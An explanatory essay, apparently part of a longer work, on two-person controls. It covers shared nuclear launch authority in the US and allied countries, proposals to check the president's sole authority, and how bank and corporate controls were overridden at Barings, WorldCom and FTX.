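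The original plan also kept the warheads in storage until a crisis. Making the missiles ready would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, compared with 15 minutes with the warheads in place. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the warheads went onto the missiles. After that, control depended mainly on the keys. One American assessment, addressed to Secretary of State Christian Herter, questioned how the United States could claim exclusive custody when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". Britain held the other key and could make the same claim.

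Twigge and Scott conclude that the British veto over Thor was real. Only one American serviceman took part in a launch, and they find it virtually inconceivable that he could have overridden a British refusal. There was reason to doubt this veto too. The British government was under attack from the Labour opposition over American nuclear operations in Britain, and during the negotiations it asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles on American bases, which suggests that appearances mattered a good deal.

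Twigge and Scott have more doubts about the American veto. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. American engineers fixed the fault in all the missiles, but another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently in a constructive spirit. Thor never received PALs, and the last missiles left service in August 1963, a year before Kennedy's programme was due to finish. The two governments had equal rights on paper, but the British far outnumbered the Americans at the launch site. Twigge and Scott think it perhaps not impossible that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis.

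In Turkey the imbalance was at first reversed. The United States placed 15 Jupiter missiles there and 30 in Italy. Turkey was to own its missiles but not the warheads, an arrangement that Bernstein calls "cumbersome" in *Cuban Missile Crisis*. To meet a hurried schedule, American crews ran the Turkish sites while Turkish crews trained, and the first three missiles passed to the Turkish air force only in October 1962. Until then, Turkey's consent may have been legally required, but Americans operated both the missiles and the warheads. During the Cuban missile crisis that month, Kennedy and other senior officials feared that someone would fire the missiles in Turkey without authority. Italy wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive.

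The missiles have gone, but American bombs for allied aircraft remain in Europe. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022) require every two-person team to include a member of the US armed forces while the bombs are in American custody. Allied members must pass a reliability programme equivalent to the American one. Even in an emergency, custodians may hand a bomb over to allied forces only after an authenticated order to use it. The host country has no key to the bomb, but its pilots fly its aircraft, and it can refuse to let them take off. It cannot block bombs that American aircraft would carry in this way.

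## The president's sole authority and attempts to add a second person, 1972 to 2026

The US armed forces require a second person beside the technician who works on a warhead, the courier who carries its codes and the officer who launches it. But the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, a power known as sole authority. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in November 2017, Senator Tom Udall observed that the president was the only exception to the two-person rule in the nuclear chain of command, and asked whether at least one other person should have to approve a first strike (transcript published as *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Legislators and scholars had been proposing similar requirements since 1972.

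### How one person came to hold the power

The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the order to bomb Hiroshima, which President Harry Truman did not personally issue. The order also covered later bombs as they became ready. Truman took control on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman had told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

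The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy in NSC-30 in September 1948. Truman had said that summer that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Presidential control therefore began as a check on the military. As Knight-Boyle points out, its defenders now justify it mainly by the need to launch quickly, which was not Truman's concern.

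Under Truman, the president also stopped needing Britain's consent to use atomic weapons. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill had agreed that neither country would use them against anyone else without the other's consent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that agreement. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee went to Washington in December 1950 to ask for a written promise of consultation, Truman would say only that he wanted to keep Attlee informed. In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they intended to consult them "if time permits".

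For decades, however, the president was not the only person who could start a nuclear war. President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Lyndon Johnson revised those orders on the unanimous advice of his advisers. The last advance permission appears to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Presidents have thus given up some speed for better control, at least when the people losing power were their subordinates.

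### What authentication proves

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. In the first case, satellites have detected missiles, commanders have called the president into a conference, and the president probably has less than ten minutes to decide. In the second, nobody has attacked and there is no deadline. The order then takes the same route in both cases:

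1. A military aide brings the "football", a briefcase with a list of prepared strike options and communications equipment.
2. The president contacts a command centre, normally the one at the Pentagon, and proves his or her identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit".
3. The centre sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which includes the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute.
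4. The crews authenticate the message and launch. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

The president's card confirms who is calling, and the crews' check confirms that the message came through the proper channel. A president who is drunk, deluded or badly misinformed would pass both checks. A sane president who loses the card can fail the first one. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered it from a hospital bin.

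Accounts differ on who relays the president's launch order to the crews. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019), an essay on whether one person or several should control nuclear weapons, describes the order as passing through a top-level officer, such as the head of Strategic Command. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, replied that in practice a colonel and a few junior staff typically run the Pentagon's emergency centre and would send the order straight to the crews. By his account, the most senior generals would receive it at the same time as the crews, too late to intervene effectively. Kehler expects the officers at the centre to question an unexpected order and to bring in senior officials. If Blair is right, this check depends on a colonel being willing to delay the president's order.

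William Perry, a former secretary of defense, has said that the secretary's role is advisory, although many people assume that the secretary must confirm the president's order. Wellerstein concludes that a determined president could easily bypass the secretary.

### Relying on officers to refuse

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president". He lost his job for asking, as Wellerstein recounts in *The President and the Bomb* (2016). Wellerstein's explanation is that officers may suspect a president of being unfit, but that nuclear deterrence loses credibility if they begin to question launch orders.

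Hering could not have answered the question from a launch centre, because a crew receives a short coded message with no reasons attached. Kehler, who spent part of his early career in those centres, told the senators that he had no way of knowing whether a target was lawful and relied on the people above him. Brian McKeon, a former senior Pentagon official, said that the system protects a 23-year-old lieutenant from having to make that decision, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2019). Someone else therefore has to judge whether the order is lawful.

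The usual answer is that senior commanders would refuse an unlawful order, as military law requires. Kehler explained that a nuclear strike, like any other, must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause harm out of proportion to its purpose. When Senator Ron Johnson asked what he would have done with an order that had skipped the normal process, Kehler said he would have answered, "I am not ready to proceed." Johnson asked what would happen then, and Kehler replied, "I do not know exactly."

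McKeon said the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the commander to comply. If the commander still resisted, McKeon said, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander", though he thought this would be a constitutional crisis. An officer's refusal would gain time and alert other people, which could matter a great deal. But the president could then turn to someone else, as a leader can whenever an approval doesn't have to come from a particular person.

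The law also gives officers limited grounds for refusing a launch order. Military lawyers review the prepared strike options, and Kehler said they settle questions of legality before an option goes on the list. An officer ordered to carry out one of those options would therefore have to object to its use in the particular circumstances. Officers are supposed to presume that orders from a proper authority are lawful, and disobeying a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty.

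A strike can also be lawful and still be a terrible decision. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, suggested to Knight-Boyle that killing 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, provided someone could show the lawyers that it would. Weaver is not very worried about a president who goes mad in peacetime, but he sees little protection against one who is erratic in a war. Wellerstein also dislikes the "crazy president" scenario. He argues that mental illness can be subtle and methodical, and that a sane president with bellicose advisers can make a disastrous decision in a crisis. The officers who receive such an order might not recognize it as insane.

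According to Knight-Boyle, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger became so concerned about President Richard Nixon's behaviour in 1974 that he told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. The evidence for this is weak. Wellerstein wrote in 2016 that nobody had substantiated the story historically. A reader responded with Schlesinger's obituary in *The New York Times*, according to which he confirmed it years later. There was apparently no written order.

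General Mark Milley's case is better documented. Around the time of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if they received a launch order from President Donald Trump. He also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. Milley defended his conduct before a House committee that September.

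Neither man had the power to withhold consent. The secretary's role was advisory, and the chairman is not in the chain of command. The officers below them did not have to follow their instructions, and the president could have dismissed either man. If the officers had obeyed those instructions anyway, an appointed official would have taken over an elected president's power without legal authority. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, national security scholars whom Knight-Boyle quotes, call a solution that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing "unreliable".

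### The case for one decision-maker

Feaver told the senators that nuclear weapons must always be available when a president properly orders their use, and must never be used by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one of these demands often make the other harder to meet. Defenders of sole authority accept two-person rules for everyone below the president, but think that a second person at the top would make it less certain that the weapons are available when a president properly orders their use.

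The best-known argument for sole authority is speed. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and warning, assessment and transmission use up much of that time. If the second person is asleep, confused or hard to reach, the United States could lose its land-based missiles before anyone can order their launch. The argument is stronger for India and Pakistan, whose missiles have much less distance to cover.

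Wellerstein accepts that this argument can't be dismissed, but notes that it assumes a need to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Perry and Blair have argued that the United States could absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards. Missile submarines can operate for weeks or months, but Blair thought that the command system might last only minutes under attack, and that making it last as long as the submarines would take massive investment. Without that investment, a president who waits might still have weapons but no dependable way to order their use. The argument about speed doesn't help to justify sole authority when the president initiates the launch, because there is no incoming attack to beat.

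The argument from deterrence applies even if the second person would answer at once. An enemy might hope to paralyse the United States by killing one of the two people, or might count on them to disagree. Senator Marco Rubio warned that allies who lost faith in American protection could seek nuclear weapons of their own. Wellerstein considers this a worthy concern, but replies that nuclear powers already accept complications for the sake of safety, including two-person rules and coded locks, and that military commanders sometimes resisted those on the same grounds. The requirement could also lapse under conditions fixed in advance, leaving the president to decide alone, so that an enemy would gain nothing by killing the second person.

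Others argue that one person should make so grave a decision, much as Hamilton argued about executive power in general. Wellerstein compares this to Plato's claim that a ship must have only one captain, and objects that Plato went on to recommend dictatorship. He would rather consult research on how groups of different sizes behave. According to a colleague's summary of one early finding, two people get things done, while three or more "gum up the works". Wellerstein does not offer this as proof, but if it holds for nuclear decisions, it is a reason to avoid committees, not to reject a second person.

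Truman's own reason for sole presidential authority was civilian control, and it has good historical support. Wellerstein thinks that presidents held back more aggressive military advisers several times, at least through the 1960s. But he points out that two civilians can exercise civilian control as well as one can. The public now counts mostly on generals to stop a reckless president, which is arguably a bigger departure from civilian control than adding a second civilian would be.

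Another argument for sole authority is democratic. Feaver said of a president facing an attack that the voters "chose him to make that decision", and Rubio made a similar point. This is a serious objection to giving an unelected official a veto, but a weaker one to giving a veto to a second elected official. Voters also choose a president up to four years before the decision, and they cannot reverse a launch at the next election.

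The 1946 Act covers the transfer of weapons to the armed forces and does not say who may order their use. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. Some defenders also argue that the law already settles the question, but Wellerstein calls this a red herring. McKeon, who doubted the wisdom of requiring a second signature, told the senators that a president already needs authorization from Congress to start a war with a nuclear-armed country.

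People who defend sole authority often reassure the public that somebody would stop an obviously mad order. Wellerstein asks them, "why not formalize it?" If it is good that someone can refuse, the law could say who may do so and when, and if it is dangerous, the possibility should reassure nobody. With an informal veto, the president cannot be sure that a justified order will go through, and the public cannot be sure that anyone will stop an unjustified one.

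A defender could answer that informality keeps refusals rare, because an officer who risks prison will presumably refuse only an outrageous order, while an official with a legal right to refuse might use it in a close case. Rubio feared something similar when he warned against "bunker lawyers" who disobey any order they disagree with. This is reasonable, but the fear of prison can also make an officer carry out an outrageous order.

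### Who the second person would be

Most of the proposals apply only to first use, meaning a nuclear strike that is not a response to another nuclear strike. The president could still order retaliation alone, which avoids most of the argument about speed.

Representative Ron Dellums made an early proposal in 1972, and Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, made one in 1975. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2017 and again in January 2025. Betts and Waxman published their plan in 2017, and Representative Scott Peters introduced a similar bill in May 2025. In 2018, Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, proposed that the president should need the consent of the first two people in line for the presidency, usually the vice-president and the Speaker of the House.

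| Proposal | Whose agreement the president needs | When | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dellums | Congress | First use | No |
| Stone | A majority of a group of congressional leaders | First use | No |
| Markey and Lieu | Congress | First use | No |
| Betts and Waxman | The secretary of defense and the attorney general, or their designees | Any use, except under enemy attack | Yes |
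| Peters | The secretary of defense | First use | Yes |
| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | The vice-president and the Speaker | Any use, if they can be reached in time | No |

Under the Betts and Waxman plan, the secretary of defense would certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. This would give a reluctant official clear legal grounds to refuse, which Schlesinger and Milley lacked. But the president nominates both officials and can dismiss them, and a designee may be even easier to replace. The plan would slow a president down and probably stop an impulsive order, but it would do less against a president who prepared for weeks by appointing people likely to agree.

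Congress could try to protect the two officials from dismissal, but *Trump v. Slaughter* made such protection harder to defend. The Supreme Court reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president. That reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a defense secretary who refuses a military order than to a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

The president cannot dismiss members of Congress, but requiring their agreement raises other problems. Wellerstein doubts that the bills' backers expect Congress ever to approve a first strike, and he regards the bills as disguised bans on first use. Even asking for approval could set off an international crisis. Stone's smaller group would be quicker, but his list has 14 posts. If a different person held each one, eight would have to agree, so seven could block a strike. Wellerstein also mentions a later criticism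 of Stone's plan, that members of Congress are often more bellicose than the president.

Rules about first use also don't cover retaliation. Wellerstein asks whether the president would have a "blank check" to retaliate if terrorists set off a nuclear bomb, or if a small country fired a single missile that failed in flight. A president could respond to either with a needlessly large strike without anyone's agreement.

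Gronlund, Wright and Fetter's plan best prevents the president from dismissing someone who refuses to approve a strike. The vice-president and the Speaker have both won elections, and the president can't dismiss either of them. The vice-president is usually a political ally, but the Speaker may belong to the other party. The president and both of the others must agree, so any one of them can block a strike. The plan has its own constitutional difficulty because it gives a legislator a part in commanding the armed forces.

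It also depends heavily on its exception, under which the president decides alone if the others cannot be reached in time. Suppose each of the two others can be reached in 90% of crises, independently of the other. Both would be available in 81% of crises. In the remaining 19%, the president would act unchecked under the exception, but without the exception the United States could not respond. A real attack might well cut off both people at once, and someone has to decide when they count as unreachable. If the president or the president's staff can decide that, they can suspend the rule.

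### Arrangements in other countries

Several other nuclear powers appear to require more than one senior leader to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Governments keep the details secret, and Wellerstein's account describes the situation as of 2019.

In France, the president holds half of the codes, and the president's personal military aide, a senior officer, holds the other half. Another general then authenticates the order and passes it on. It is unclear whether the aide could start the process. Neither the president nor the aide can act alone, but the aide seems unlikely to defy the president.

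In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for authorizing a nuclear strike, and at least two of the three must authorize it. It is unknown whether the president must be one of them. Either way, the other two can block a launch the president wants only if both refuse, and the president appoints both. If any two are enough, the minister and the general could also launch without the president.

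Israel may require the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister. Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers, in which case another minister reportedly takes the second role. A prime minister can dismiss a minister, though in a coalition that may bring down the government.

China is believed to require the heads of two committees to authorize a nuclear strike, but the head of state currently leads both. Wellerstein therefore treats the system as equivalent to the American one for as long as one person holds both posts. Requiring two officeholders to agree gives no protection when the same person can hold both offices. Israel closes this gap with a substitute minister.

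### The official position in the United States

The 2017 hearing was the first that either chamber's foreign affairs committee had held on the subject since 1976. All three witnesses urged Congress to be cautious about changing the procedures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority*. McKeon thought it would be a mistake to change the system because of distrust of one president, and said he had struggled to find a principled way to limit the president's power within the executive branch. Feaver was more open to proposals that apply only when there is plenty of time, though he too was wary of legislation.

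The government's position has not changed since. In November 2024 the Defense Department told Congress that President Joe Biden's new guidance on nuclear weapons "reaffirms that the President remains the sole authority" to direct their use. But in a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority.

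Knight-Boyle reviewed the alternatives for the Federation of American Scientists in 2025 and rejected a two-person rule for the president. The secretary of defense, the most common candidate, is an unelected official whom the president appoints, so the veto would be undemocratic and weak. Whoever held it might be dead or out of reach in a crisis, or might disagree with the president and leave the country unable to respond to an attack. The objection to an unelected appointee does not apply to the vice-president and the Speaker, but they too could be unavailable or block a response. An exception for emergencies would address much of that problem but would leave the president unchecked in those emergencies.

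Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons. She means this as a criticism of keeping the weapons, and thinks only eliminating them would remove the danger. She doubts that Congress would pass a restriction even in favourable political conditions. A president could adopt one without Congress, but the next president could cancel it, and she expects no president will want to limit the office's power.

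## Banks and companies: rogue traders and executives who override controls, 1977 to 2026

A US president can order a nuclear strike alone, but a bank clerk usually needs a colleague to send a large payment. Many large dollar payments go through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system, which accepts single payments of up to $999,999,999.99. Fedwire settles each payment immediately and the sending bank cannot revoke it, so the bank has to catch a fraudulent payment before sending it.

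### One payment from entry to release

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many American banks. FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), part of the manual its examiners use, lists the controls they should look for. Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to wire $5 million to a new supplier. In a bank with those controls, the payment would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator has already given one employee the right to enter payments and another the right to approve them. The administrator can do neither.
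2. Staff check that the request really came from the manufacturer, for example by calling back.
3. The first employee enters the payment. The software blocks it if it exceeds that employee's dollar limit, comes outside permitted hours or goes to a prohibited country. A new recipient calls for extra checks.
4. The second employee compares the entry with the customer's request and approves it. Only then does the payment go to Fedwire.
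5. Someone later compares the bank's payments with records from a different system.

A clerk who wants to steal the $5 million therefore needs the approver's help or login. Examiners check that nobody who can send payments has more than one set of credentials, since one person with two logins could act as both employees. They also check that nobody who has left the bank is still on the list of users. The comparison in the last step comes too late to recover the money, but it makes a theft harder to hide.

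These controls do less to restrain the people who run the bank. Managers decide who may enter and approve payments, and they or the board set the limits. A chief executive who can instruct the administrator can order that approval rights go to someone more compliant. The FDIC expects banks to review such changes through a formal process, which would at least leave a record for someone independent to read.

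### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762, collapsed in February 1995 after one employee, Nick Leeson, had both traded futures in Singapore and run the office that settled and recorded those trades. That office had its own clerks, but they reported to Leeson.

In July 1992 Leeson opened an account numbered 88888, supposedly for trading errors. He moved losing trades into it and had a programmer remove the account from most of the reports that went to London. The hidden loss was about £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later and £208 million at the end of 1994. The accounts that London saw showed large profits, so his superiors thought he was a star trader.

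The exchange demanded cash deposits against the losing positions, and Leeson asked Barings' London office for the money. The office sent hundreds of millions of pounds without checking his requests against customers' trades. A settlement manager who didn't answer to Leeson would have seen both the account and the demands for cash. In January 1995 an earthquake in Kobe pushed Japanese share prices down, and Leeson bet heavily on a recovery. By the end of February he had lost £827 million, more than the bank's entire capital. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1.

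In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson could override the controls because he managed both trading and settlement. They recommended taking the settlement work away from him, but his superiors had not done so when the bank failed.

Leeson was an insider whom managers in London could have replaced at any time, but he also led the clerks in Singapore. Barings had different people trading and keeping the records, at least to some extent, but this separation achieved little while Leeson gave orders to both groups.

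### When robbers hold both key-holders

Leeson could act alone because the duties were not really separate. The Brink's-Mat and Northern Bank robbers, described earlier, got past separate duties by coercing both people.

The Brink's-Mat insider also gave the gang a key to the warehouse's front door and details of the alarm, according to Pedersen. Six armed men left with three tons of gold in 76 boxes. In Belfast, robbers posing as police officers entered one bank official's home and took his wife away. Neither he nor his colleague raised the alarm at work the next day, and the robbers then took two hours to remove the cash.

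Honesty gave no protection in either case. Pedersen observes that early guidance called for key-holders with integrity and prudence but did not cover the risk of threats to them or their families.

One remedy is to keep the second person out of the robbers' reach. Pedersen describes a security consultant's advice that one employee enter a credit union alone in the morning while another watches from outside, with a phone line open between them. The employee inside cannot open the vault without the watcher, who can call the police. This might stop robbers waiting in the building, but it would have done little in Belfast, where the gang took hostages the night before.

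A limit that neither employee can lift works better against threats. If a time lock keeps the vault shut until morning, or software caps the amount two clerks can send, robbers cannot get more by threatening the employees. The armed forces use the same principle when they withhold launch codes from a missile crew.

### The price of a supervisor's silence

A dishonest employee is more likely to bribe a colleague than to take hostages. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of this kind of bargain. In the model, a supervisor watches an agent, who does the work, on behalf of a principal, who owns the business. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent wants to hide, and can suppress the proof but cannot forge it. In Tirole's version the proof concerns how productive the agent can be, and an agent who hides it earns more for less effort, but the algebra is much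 the same when the proof concerns theft.

Let B be what the agent gains if the supervisor suppresses the proof. The agent will pay a bribe of up to B. Bribes are awkward to pay and to spend, so suppose that each dollar is worth only k dollars to the supervisor, where k is between 0 and 1. The largest possible bribe is then worth kB. If the principal pays a reward R for producing the proof, the supervisor will do so when

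R ≥ kB.

If the agent stands to gain $100,000 and k is 0.6, the reward must be at least $60,000. If the supervisor finds proof in one inspection out of ten, the principal pays an average of at least $6,000 per inspection for honest reporting.

The principal can reduce this cost by making bribes harder to arrange, which lowers k. Rotating staff helps because strangers are riskier to bribe. The principal can also reduce B, so that there is less to hide. In Tirole's model, the principal does this by giving the agent weaker incentives, which reduces output. A bank does it by limiting how much any employee can send.

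A second supervisor can also help. Suppose two supervisors have the same proof and either can report it. The agent has to bribe both from the same $100,000, so a reward of $30,000 for each is enough. This assumes the agent has to bribe both to keep the proof hidden, and that neither supervisor can fabricate proof. A supervisor who can fabricate it might extort money from an honest agent by threatening to claim the reward.

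Tirole's model has no check on the principal. The principal writes the contracts and keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else, so the design protects the principal from the other two. But a chief executive can steal from shareholders or deceive them. The chief executive also sets the supervisor's pay, and so can reduce R to zero and threaten to dismiss anyone who reports. If losing the job would cost the supervisor D, someone else has to offer at least D plus the value of any bonus for staying quiet. In the United States, the government can make that offer. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, has been able to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, an offer that the accountants at WorldCom did not have in 2001.

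### WorldCom: an order from the finance chief

WorldCom was one of the largest American telephone companies. Its biggest expense was "line costs", the fees it paid to carry calls and data over other companies' networks. From 1999 to early 2002, its finance staff made $9.25 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries, according to the board's inquiry (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003, *Report of Investigation*). About $7.3 billion of these entries reduced reported line costs, and $958 million increased reported revenue.

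The finance staff used two main methods to cut reported line costs. In 1999 and 2000 they drew about $3.3 billion from reserves set aside for expected bills. When those reserves ran low, the staff began to record line costs as equipment purchases. Companies spread the cost of equipment over many years, so most of the expense disappeared from the current accounts. In the second quarter of 2001 this turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a reported profit of $159 million.

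Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, directed the scheme. He instructed David Myers, the controller, who passed the instructions to Buford Yates, the director of general accounting. Yates directly supervised two accountants, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, according to a U.S. Department of Justice indictment. He told them that Sullivan and Myers wanted $828 million from a reserve account, according to a University of New Mexico case study. The idea of treating line costs as an asset may have come from a subordinate. Channel Futures' *WorldCom Execs Concealed Glut, Investigators Say* quotes an e-mail in which a manager suggested to Myers and Yates that the company could put its underused network "into an inventory or prepaid account".

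The entries were conspicuous, with one for exactly $334,000,000 and another for exactly $560,000,000, both made weeks after the quarter had ended. General accounting staff would enter such sums after an e-mail or a spoken instruction, without supporting documents.

WorldCom did divide the work. Staff in Mississippi made the entries, a group in Texas kept the equipment records, and another group approved spending on equipment. The false entries didn't match the normal process, so several of these people had to adjust their own records by hand. By the second quarter of 2001 they had told each other of their doubts, and by the fourth quarter some were thinking of leaving. Yet none of them took effective action to stop or expose the scheme until the spring of 2002.

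Beresford and colleagues attribute this mainly to fear. WorldCom was among the largest and best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi, and staff believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. When one employee asked Yates about a discrepancy, Yates reportedly threatened to throw him out of the window if he showed the auditors the numbers. Others trusted Sullivan, who had won an award from a magazine for finance chiefs, and assumed he had found a loophole. Sullivan had also given seven managers and their spouses $20,000 per couple out of his own bonus, though the managers said he asked for nothing in return.

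Some people did refuse, and their cases show how little a refusal is worth when someone else can make the same entry.

| Who refused | Amount | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| David Schneeman, acting finance chief of an internet subsidiary | $50 million | Vinson made the entry at headquarters |
| Dolores DiCicco, vice president of wireless finance | $150 million | A manager in general accounting made the entry |
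| An accountant in the group that handled domestic line costs | $255 million | The money came from a reserve for other expenses |

Myers had told Schneeman, "Book it right now, I can't wait another minute." DiCicco refused several times, including to Sullivan, and told her staff to refuse any order to make the entry. The manager who made it told investigators that he didn't remember doing so, and that large round entries were not unusual.

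One refusal held late in 2000, when the line-cost accountants said they had no excess reserves left and two senior executives supported them. Myers and Yates stopped asking that group, but the following quarter the scheme moved to the equipment accounts, where those accountants' consent was no longer needed. Neither senior executive appears to have considered whether the requests themselves were improper.

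### How the fraud came out

WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the false equipment entries in the spring of 2002, although they reported in most respects to Sullivan and mostly reviewed operations rather than the financial accounts. In July 2001, when they began to look at line costs, Myers had an employee block their access to the part of the ledger that contained headquarters' adjustments.

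Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, resigned in April 2002. Within two months the internal auditors began reviewing equipment spending, and they continued even though Sullivan and Myers discouraged them. Myers eventually admitted that he could not support the entries. The findings went to the audit committee, whose directors Sullivan could not dismiss. The committee gave Sullivan a chance to justify the accounting, but he persuaded neither the company nor its new outside auditors. The board dismissed him and obtained Myers's resignation. On 25 June WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.852 billion, and less than a month later it filed for bankruptcy.

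Beresford and colleagues found clear evidence that Ebbers knew of some methods for inflating revenue, but no direct evidence that he knew about the false equipment entries. They could not interview him. In 2005 a jury convicted Ebbers of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Sullivan, who testified against him, received five years. Vinson, who had obeyed orders, pleaded guilty and received five months.

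FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, had fewer controls to override. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm called Alameda Research. Colleagues testified that they altered the exchange's software on his instructions so that Alameda could withdraw money it did not have. Alameda used billions of dollars of customers' deposits. The executive who took over FTX in bankruptcy reported that supervisors approved ordinary expenses by posting emojis in an online chat. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year sentence in March 2024. *Beyond Bankman-Fried* (2024), an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, points out that a position at the top lets people override controls meant to prevent fraud.

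### Losses by rank and by number of people

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about fraud that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, and losses rise steeply with the fraudster's rank.

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Dismissed | Not punished by employer |
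|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

The gap is wider in banking and financial services, where the median loss was $64,000 in cases involving employees and $1.4 million in cases involving owners or executives. Only 9% of the 439 cases in that industry involved owners or executives, so the $1.4 million median is based on about 40 cases.

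The median loss also rises with the number of perpetrators, from $55,000 for one to $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that groups are better at getting round controls, which is plausible. But the median for a pair is $62,500 a head, not much more than one person takes alone. Some of the increase may occur because larger schemes need more people and have more money to share.

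Of the cases in the survey, 49% involved at least two people. This figure does not measure how often two-person rules fail, because the survey leaves out frauds that were prevented, such as when a clerk gave up because a colleague would not cooperate. It also does not separate out the cases in which a two-person rule applied.

The sample also probably underrepresents small frauds, because each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It leaves out frauds that nobody discovered or solved, because the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. About 43% of the cases came from the United States and Canada. Executives usually control more money than clerks do, so weaker checks do not account for all of the larger losses they cause.

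Examiners named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, second to a lack of controls (33%). The share was about the same for employees, managers and executives, so the category must include junior staff who got around a rule as well as managers or executives who ordered others to ignore one.

### What the law did about override

International auditing standards treat management override as a significant risk in every company, including those with honest managers and good controls. Managers can override controls in ways that are hard to predict, and the record of approvals may still look perfect. Auditors must therefore test accounting entries directly, look for bias in managers' estimates, and ask for the business reason behind unusual transactions. American auditors received similar requirements in late 2002. These tests should catch entries like WorldCom's,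 which were large, round, undocumented and made after the end of a quarter.

The main American law on internal controls came from a bribery scandal. In the mid-1970s more than 400 companies admitted to questionable payments, many of which they had hidden in false accounts or secret funds. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 banned bribes to foreign officials and required companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate books and maintain adequate accounting controls.

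Among other things, the act requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". This protects a company from a clerk who pays a friend, but a payment that the chief executive properly authorizes meets the requirement. The duty to keep accurate books goes further, because a false entry is unlawful whoever orders it. In 1988 Congress made it a crime to knowingly circumvent a company's accounting controls. Executives could then go to prison for overriding the controls, although they were still in charge of running them.

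Congress was already considering reform when WorldCom made its announcement. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2002, a member noted that the House had passed its own accounting bill in April, with a way to recover executives' profits from misconduct. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002. For public companies, it changed some of the answers to the three questions about appointment, replacement and control of the rule:

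- An audit committee of independent directors, and not the finance chief, hires, pays and can dismiss the outside auditor.
- The committee must provide a confidential, anonymous way for employees to complain about accounting.
- The chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts, and must tell the auditor and the committee about any fraud by managers with a significant role in the controls, however small.
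- Managers must assess the company's controls each year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must examine them too.
- Executives may not coerce or mislead the auditor, or retaliate against employees who report fraud.

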